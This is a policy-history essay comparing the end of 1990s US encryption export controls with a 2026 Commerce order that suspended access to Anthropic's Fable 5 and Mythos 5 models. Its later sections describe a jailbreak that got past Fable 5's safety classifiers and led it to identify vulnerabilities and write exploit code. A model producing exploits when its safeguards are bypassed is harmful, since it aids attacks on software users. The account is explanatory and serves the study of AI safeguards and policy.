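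### What changed and what stayed

Before the White House issued *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), a company exporting products with keys longer than 56 bits generally had to include key recovery or sell to a favoured kind of customer, such as a bank or an insurer. The new policy dropped this requirement. After one technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to private buyers without a licence, and retail software to foreign governments as well. Foreigners working for American firms in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on encryption.

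The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put the policy into force on 14 January 2000 with *Revisions to Encryption Items*. A company could ship to private customers 30 days after sending the bureau a complete request for review, unless the bureau objected. The rule also exempted published source code if its author charged no royalties on products built from it and emailed the bureau a copy or the web address. An earlier draft had left this exemption out, and companies and privacy groups had complained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

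Several controls stayed:

- The government still reviewed most products before their first export.
- Companies had to report many of their sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits.
- Foreign governments could buy specialized, non-retail products only under a licence.
- Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained forbidden.

That October, a second rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

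In return for relaxing the controls, the administration asked Congress to help the police. Its bill would have set rules for getting keys from third parties, kept the FBI's decryption methods secret in court and given the Bureau's technical centre $80 million over four years. According to the ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* (1999), the administration had dropped an earlier plan to make it easier for police to enter homes secretly and disable computer security. No member of that Congress introduced the bill.

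### The government's own explanation

At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked whether corporations had pushed the administration into relaxing encryption controls. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said no, and that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had written the first draft because the department needed strong encryption more than anyone. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the report to the president behind the new policy, states that the department had 2.1 million computers and that about 95% of its communications used public circuits or commercial products.

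Hamre also denied that the new policy was a relaxation. The old rules had varied by country, industry and key length, and he said their complexity had led to mistakes and security risks. But Attorney General Janet Reno had said at the same briefing that the policy "substantially relaxes export controls". She conceded that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result.

The military's dependence on commercial products was a real security reason to want good encryption on the market, but it doesn't explain the timing very well, since that dependence had been growing for years. Cohen and colleagues also gave commercial reasons: electronic commerce needed strong encryption, foreign products were getting better, and American companies should keep their competitive edge. So Hamre's denial doesn't rule out industry influence, because companies might have persuaded the Defense Department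 before it wrote its draft.

### Eleven interviews

The most direct evidence about motives comes from Jarvis and Martin, who asked people involved in the policy why key escrow, later called key recovery, had ended. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11 by video between January and March 2021, asking everyone the same questions. They tested four explanations: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court rulings, disagreement in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. Most interviewees gave the industry explanation.

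The sample was small, and the interviewees were recalling events more than 20 years old. Nobody from the cabinet or the FBI's staff took part, although one interviewee, Dorothy Denning, had advised the Bureau. Former officials may still have been unable to discuss classified matters. Lobbyists and campaigners had reasons to overstate their importance, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that some interviewees may have been defending their legacies.

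Bruce McConnell is probably the most useful witness, because he co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997 and had no product to sell. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He recalled that by late 1997 people in government generally felt it was too late to contain encryption, so there was little point in holding American companies back.

The study dates the end of key escrow to about that time. But the administration kept rewarding key recovery with easier exports until 1998 for 56-bit products and 1999 for stronger ones. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why officials lost faith in key recovery, but weaker evidence of why they freed exports two years later.

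### Public knowledge and foreign products

By the 1990s cryptographers had their own journal and held annual conferences on several continents, and anyone could download PGP, a free email encryption program. The interviewees doubted that this had worried policy makers much. PGP was too hard for most people to use, and McConnell called it "background noise". Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency would gladly have let amateurs write encryption if it could have stopped every company with annual revenue above $10 million from doing so. The agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

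Foreign companies were a more serious concern. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an American trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1997 the security firm Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Researchers at George Washington University counted over 800 foreign products in June 1999.

These counts proved that foreign suppliers existed, but not that they were beating American competitors. The association said its 1993 figures showed that the United States had lost its lead in encryption, but American products were well ahead in the 1997 count, though the two surveys may have counted differently. The 1999 study confirmed strong encryption in only 167 of the foreign products, about a fifth. None of the surveys measured how many people used the products.

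In March 1998, Network Associates, the American company that had bought PGP, announced that a Swiss firm had built a version with 128-bit keys from the specifications in a printed book. The book was legal to export, and Network Associates gave no technical help. A Dutch firm sold the software under the PGP name, so European customers could buy a well-known American product that no American could legally ship to them.

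Public knowledge therefore mattered mostly because it gave foreign companies the means to compete. It also let outsiders check the government's claims. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a civil liberties group that coordinated the 1997 technical study of key recovery, said the study "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing". No interviewee thought technical criticism, including Matt Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip, had decided the outcome.

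### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Three men challenged the export rules in court, arguing that source code is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts applying it are especially wary of prior restraint, which means making people get official permission before they publish.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, a type of algorithm the government let people export, into an encryption program. In 1995 he sued for the right to publish it without a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech and that the State Department's licensing of it was an unlawful prior restraint. After control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about Commerce's rules in August 1997.

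The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. Earlier Supreme Court cases had set three conditions for a system of licensing speech, as the Congressional Research Service explains:

1. Officials may hold up publication only for a fixed, short time.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The government must go to court itself to suppress the speech and must prove its case there.

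Commerce's system met none of them. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy interests, which the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". The dissenting judge thought the majority had misunderstood what source code was for. In the judge's view, most people used it to protect their messages, not to express ideas, so exporting it was closer to an action than to speech.

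In March 1996, Judge Charles Richey ruled against Philip Karn, the engineer who had permission to export a textbook but not a disk of the code printed in it. Richey held that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it, so the rule only had to serve an important public interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. Karn argued that the code was already available abroad, but Richey said that was a foreign policy question for the president.

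Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he needed licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter containing encryption code. He sued and lost in 1998, but won an appeal in April 2000, when the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that judges should also consider what the code can do, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish. It left that question to the trial court.

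None of the cases had produced a final ruling on the controls by January 2001, because the government kept changing the disputed rules. The 1996 move to the Commerce Department sent Karn's case back to the trial court. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announcement, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision for Bernstein so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. It then returned the case to the original three judges to consider the January 2000 rules. In February, Commerce told Bernstein he could post his code. The trial court in Junger's case also had to consider the new rules. The Sixth Circuit's opinion that code is speech remained in force, but no appeals court decision striking down the licensing system did.

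The interviewees disagreed about the court cases more than about anything else. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that the rulings were the "main driver" and that they and a broader public outcry over privacy had brought key escrow "to its knees". He was also the only interviewee who dismissed industry's influence, saying "I didn't see industry as being a big influencer". Jarvis and Martin question whether he could see the lobbying from the NSA's information assurance directorate, the side of the agency that protects American communications. The doubt is fair, but most of the other interviewees were just as far removed from the legal advice the administration received.

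McConnell said the policy papers his committee sent to senior officials never mentioned the cases as relevant to key escrow. The omission was understandable in 1997, since the government had won one case and was still fighting Bernstein's. Jarvis and Martin also describe a victory for Junger in 1996, but the Congressional Research Service, which covers the litigation in more detail, records no such ruling.

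McConnell's time on the committee ended before the Ninth Circuit ruled, so he can't settle whether the courts influenced the 1999 decision. The exemption for published source code suggests that they did, because it addressed Bernstein's complaint almost exactly, but this is not conclusive because supporters of open-source software had asked for the same thing.

### Congress

Members of Congress introduced many bills on encryption and passed none that changed the controls. The main ones pulled in different directions:

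| Bill | Year | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-CODE Act | 1996 and 1997 | Forbid compulsory key recovery and loosen export limits | No law |
| Secure Public Networks Act | 1997 | Encourage key recovery and allow exports of any strength with it | Approved by a Senate committee |
| SAFE Act | 1997 and 1999 | Loosen export limits; the 1999 bill also forbade compulsory key recovery | Five committees each time, no vote by the full House |
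| PROTECT Act | 1999 | Allow 64-bit exports at once and a new 128-bit standard by 2002 | Approved by a Senate committee |

Congress came closest to requiring key recovery in the United States in September 1997, when the House Intelligence Committee rewrote the SAFE Act to require it after FBI director Louis Freeh asked for it. Vice President Gore said Freeh had expressed the FBI's view, not a new administration policy. The House Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach a vote, let the competing versions die.

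An earlier, 2003 study of key escrow concluded that the White House gave up because Congress would otherwise have forced it to. But the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed put little weight on Congress. Dempsey, a former congressional lawyer, remembered a large group in the middle in Congress who didn't claim to understand the issue.

By 1999 the threat of legislation was greater. The SAFE Act had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the 435-member House but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted. The administration was plainly worried. Hamre told reporters that the only people the act would make safe were spies, and that his department would ask the president to veto it. He objected that both the SAFE and PROTECT bills would abolish the pre-export review and post-export reports that the new policy kept.

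The government appears to have given up limits on key length, which it expected to lose, to save the controls it valued more. The new policy allowed longer keys than the PROTECT Act would have allowed at first. Hamre said the chairmen of the House Intelligence and Armed Services committees supported his request for protection from legislation. Pressure from Congress explains the timing better than the military's need for encryption does, though this evidence doesn't prove that Congress caused the change.

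### Industry and foreign buyers

Microsoft dominated the lobbying against the controls, mostly through trade associations, and worked alongside civil liberties groups. It argued that foreign customers would go elsewhere if American products had weak encryption or a spare key that the US government could obtain. McConnell said his committee was more receptive to this economic argument than to the arguments about privacy. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, recalled President Clinton telling him in late 1997, "I think you have the better argument", and adding that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

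Officials also had a security argument for allowing encryption exports. William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at Commerce, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". That fits the 1999 policy, which let companies export almost any encryption product once the government had examined it.

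Key recovery also needed support from other governments. A French company would hardly buy a product if only the US government could demand its keys, but it might accept one if France and its neighbours ran similar schemes. The administration took the idea to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where France backed it but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. The OECD's 1997 guidelines said that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys. The Congressional Research Service reads this as neither endorsement nor rejection, although Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, remembered the OECD explicitly rejecting the American proposal.

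In October 1997, the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring through key access schemes might prefer to stay offline. Canada, Finland, France, Germany and Taiwan later loosened or abolished their own key recovery rules. Without an international system, an American company selling key recovery would have been at a disadvantage in most of its export markets.

Foreign governments also restricted encryption exports, however. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, ended an exemption for mass-market software and brought products with keys longer than 64 bits under national review. On paper, this tightened the rules for American companies' foreign rivals nine months before the United States loosened its own.

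The clearest official evidence that competition drove policy comes from 2000. In the January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration mentioned companies' concern that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The bureau promised to act if that happened, so that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. In July the White House announced looser rules for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

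### Did anyone check the market claim?

Baker accepts that industry won the argument but doubts that it deserved to. He told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at whether key escrow would ruin foreign sales. He suggested that a company could have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, with the keys held there and available only to Turkish courts. In his view, officials had no way to argue back, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

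The NSA had helped the Commerce Department produce a market study, released in January 1996, and the National Research Council had tried at length to measure the sales lost to export limits. The council found lost sales hard to define. An American company might not bid because it expected the government to refuse a licence, or it might offer 40-bit encryption and lose. A foreign buyer might avoid American suppliers and never say why. Encryption was usually a small part of a larger product, so it was unclear how much of the product's price to count as a loss.

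Industry's estimates varied accordingly. One trade group estimated that the revenue at risk for American companies in 2000 would be $3 billion to $6 billion from encryption products and another $30 billion to $60 billion from the computer systems sold with them. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the policy would cost the whole economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. The council had concluded in 1996 that the uncertainty made any estimate of the affected market hard to use in setting policy.

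Baker's criticism is more convincing when applied to key escrow, which was his subject. Most of these studies examined what American companies lost because they couldn't sell strong encryption. They did not test whether foreign buyers would accept strong encryption with a key held in their own country, and nobody found out how many would have. The arrangement in his Turkish example might have reassured the Turkish government, but it would not have helped customers who distrusted that government, and a company with offices in ten countries would have had to deal with ten sets of key holders.

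### Were the agencies' warnings right?

Baker also said of the NSA, "we were right". He argued that criminals and terrorists now use encryption that the authorities can't break, and that society is only beginning to feel the consequences. He based this on a general observation about the present and gave no figures.

For about a decade after 2000, the record mostly contradicts him. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, published an assessment that the 1990s decision caused minimal loss of intelligence. Few people used encryption because it was expensive, awkward and slow. Meanwhile, the growth of the internet gave the agencies a "golden age", and they "ended up better off than before". Police wiretap figures from 2010 also show that encryption hardly ever got in the way.

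The same assessment supports Baker about later years. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the agency's surveillance. Partly in response, companies began building strong encryption into ordinary services, and governments could read less of the traffic. The agencies had been right that encryption would cause them serious trouble once it was easy and automatic, though they misjudged how soon that would happen. Keeping the controls might not have prevented it, since foreign companies could have offered the same services.

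### Covert access after 2000

In 1999 Cohen and colleagues asked Congress to pay for new technical tools to deal with encrypted communications, and Hamre promised money for them in the next defence budget, but none of them explained what the tools would be. Newspapers revealed part of the answer in 2013, when they reported on documents Snowden had taken that described BULLRUN, a programme the NSA ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The programme used supercomputers, secret cooperation from companies and influence over international standards to defeat common encryption. One of its aims was to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

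According to a 2010 GCHQ document, the NSA had been doing this kind of work for a decade, which would mean it started at about the time the export limits ended. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have turned to covert methods because it had lost the public argument. The timing fits, but they cite no document giving this reason, and the NSA was trying to break foreign encryption long before the 1990s.

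The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which software makes keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without attacking the encryption at all. The standard listed two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the generator used a secret number *s* in two multiplications:

output = *s* × Q

next secret number = *s* × P

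(It used one coordinate of each result and dropped 16 bits from the output.) Suppose someone knew a number *e* such that P = *e* × Q. They could multiply the output by *e*:

*e* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*e* × Q) = *s* × P

That is the next secret number, and from there they could predict everything the generator produced. The 16 missing bits would add only 65,536 possibilities to try. Nobody could feasibly calculate *e* from P and Q, but whoever chose the two points could have known it from the start.

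Researchers pointed out the generator's weakness in 2007. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, though the newspaper didn't publish the memos. Microsoft and the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had included the generator as an option. RSA, whose chief executive had campaigned against the export limits and key escrow, had made it the default in its BSAFE software library.

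If the reports are accurate, the NSA had obtained something close to key escrow without asking anyone. The Clipper chip at least had a published purpose and a procedure involving court orders and two key holders. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG didn't know that a secret key might exist, and the companies that installed it couldn't control who used that key.

### New demands for access

The police lacked the NSA's resources and kept asking companies for help. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley 2019) argues that because the old legal proposals had failed, the FBI began to dispute what was technically possible. Its director, James Comey, told the Senate in 2015 that encryption was a business-model problem, not really a technical one. His successor, Christopher Wray, suggested in 2018 that a country that could put a man on the moon could build secure access for the police. Blaze had mocked the same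 comparison the year before, likening it to saying that people could surely put a man on the sun.

Governments have also proposed ways around encryption that don't change the encryption algorithms. British officials suggested that messaging companies could silently add a government listener to a private conversation. Another proposal, client-side scanning, would have phones check users' images against a list of known child abuse images before encrypting them. Companies and civil liberties groups objected that either system would create new weaknesses and that governments could later use it for other purposes. Australia passed a law in 2018 to help its police get access to encrypted communications.

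Britain went further in early 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, according to press reports. In February Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users there. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, which could have covered Americans' data. By October there were reports of a new order limited to British users. The American government, which had tried in the 1990s to persuade its allies to accept government access to keys, was now objecting to an ally's attempt to get access.

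The European Union was divided. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for giving police lawful access to data, with a separate technical plan on encryption to follow in 2026. But in November, after more than three years of argument, the member states agreed on a position that left compulsory scanning of private messages out of a proposed child protection law.

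## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and government access before release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government early access to future models.

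### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, in Project Glasswing, a programme that looks for flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

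Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, it barred access without a licence for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complied within hours but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter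 gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

### Why Americans lost access too

A seller can follow a rule that restricts foreigners' access only if it knows which customers are foreign. A chip exporter has a named buyer and can take weeks to complete the paperwork, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

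Netscape had faced a similar problem with its browser, and most Americans ended up with the weak version it offered as a free download. In June 2026 Americans were again left with the weaker product, Anthropic's older models. Netscape could still sell its strong version in American shops, but Anthropic had no equivalent option.

The ban on foreign employees made little sense even as a security measure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

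### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can send confidentially to a single company to impose a licence requirement immediately. Commerce had used such notices before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need approval from the other departments that review ordinary licences. S&P Global (2026) reported that those departments had not reviewed the June letter.

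Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

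The second ground was a poor fit for an order that covered all foreigners, including Canadians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it that way.

Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. When someone uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and only a question and an answer travel over the internet. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the department didn't already have it.

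Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- The model's answers might count in some cases. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer could help someone build a controlled hacking tool.
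- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, but it is what the order covered.

The government's best argument for controlling access is based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works, access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that people can also recover source code from object code with enough effort, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners exempt object code. The comparison is good but not decisive, because the regulation explicitly exempts object code and has no similar exemption for AI models.

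Legion LegalTech, which had lost access because it employed developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that no export classification covers cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to settle the question.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Fox Business reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that the Amazon report had made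 the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it because the other models were available to customers. Kessler told the committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, but described none of its findings.

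These tests show that the Amazon researchers had unlocked nothing special, but they don't rule out that someone could have unlocked more. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one. Officials learned of a first jailbreak three days after release, so they had some reason to fear a worse one. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out this case for the order: the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

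Some people doubted that the jailbreak was the real cause of the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telephone company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation because Anthropic and Sacks both describe it as the trigger. Bad relations may still explain why the two sides didn't settle the matter informally.

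### The appeal from security professionals

iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders publicly asked the government to lift the controls because the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. According to EFF's summary of their open letter, security teams needed the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them with models nearly as good.

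*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, so defenders had a lot to lose. The article also objects that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model completed the attack more often.

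Attackers could find substitutes too, but weaker ones. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress in the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
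| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. They suggest that an attacker who lost access to the best American models in mid-2026 would have lost a real advantage. That advantage may not last. Fortune (2026) expected an openly available model to match Mythos's hacking ability within months, and users can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights they have downloaded.

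Foreign encryption was also a weak substitute in 1996. But the encryption controls mainly cost American companies sales, while the June order also took a defensive tool away from American security teams. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Froman thinks some countries may now prefer models they control, even inferior ones.

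### How access came back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. These were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

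Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked ordinary programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those requests to an older model.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- Officials would get early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release.
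- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. This early access did not protect the company from the order.

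### Compared with the encryption reversal

| | Encryption | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the government gave way | About seven years from the 40-bit deal of 1992 to the new policy of 1999 | 18 days |
| Main objectors | Software companies, civil liberties groups and cryptographers | Anthropic, its customers, security professionals and civil liberties groups |
| What the government gave up | Key-length limits for most private buyers | The licence requirement for two models |
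| What it kept or gained | A technical review before export, and sales reports | A stronger safeguard, and promises of early access and help with testing |

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* argues that both reversals prove governments can't contain software when similar products are available elsewhere. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones.

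That explanation fits encryption better than it fits Anthropic's models. Officials gave up most of the encryption controls after years of warnings about lost foreign sales. The choice of rival models hardly changed between 12 and 30 June 2026, and Anthropic had pointed out on the first day that other models could do the same things. The administration did have a reason to hurry, since a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein noted. But Anthropic built a new safeguard and made promises during those weeks, so the timing suggests a bargain more than a collapse of the controls.

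A hosted model is also far easier to control than encryption software was. The government could not recall copies of PGP once people had downloaded them, but Anthropic turned off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening. The order would have done little to control a model with published weights.

In both reversals, the government gave up a ban but kept the right, or at least the opportunity, to look at a product first. The 2026 arrangement for AI models and the encryption rule of January 2000 both mention 30 days, but they differ in legal status.

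### Thirty days before release

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose trusted partners to receive a model early. The order states that it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the administration probably couldn't have created such a requirement by executive order alone, because it would need authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

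OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this after a preview of the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

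The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers, what standard those models must meet, or what happens if a company declines to take part.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project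 optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that agreed the schedule (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). So an intelligence official oversees a safety agreement with private companies, much as the NSA had a large influence on commercial encryption.

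Unlike the early-access framework, the accord is mostly about how companies manage themselves. An auditor hired by a company could find problems the company missed, but has no evident power to delay a release.

### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and right think the government now licenses AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

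The June order's programme is not really voluntary if officials threaten companies that stay out of it. The administration can point out that, under the order's text, a company that releases a model without asking doesn't break it. Kessler also told the House committee that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security. But when a congressman at the same hearing asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process.

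The evidence for a full licensing system is still thin. It consists mainly of one compulsory order, which came after a release, and one request, which delayed a broad launch by about 12 days. A further sign is that, by Anthropic's own account, the company was still working with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5 after the controls ended and no licence requirement remained. "Licensing" probably describes the position of the leading American developers fairly well as long as they believe Commerce would send another letter. If a court ruled that using a hosted model isn't an export, much of that threat would disappear.

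In some ways a formal licence would be better for companies, because an ordinary export applicant has a list to consult, deadlines, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Under the 2026 framework, a developer instead talks privately with officials. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Encryption exporters' similar talks with the NSA kept many refusals out of the official figures, and informal talks about AI models could do the same.

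Many of the critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected to how the government used such a power, and it had a strong case, because the letter was secret, cited no standard and left negotiation as the only recourse.

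### Free speech, weights and hosted models

EFF argues that the principle it helped establish in the encryption cases, that code is speech, also counts against export controls on AI models. The principle applies only partly to them. Courts protected source code in cases such as Bernstein's because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Model weights are more like object code in that respect, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as an explanation of anything.

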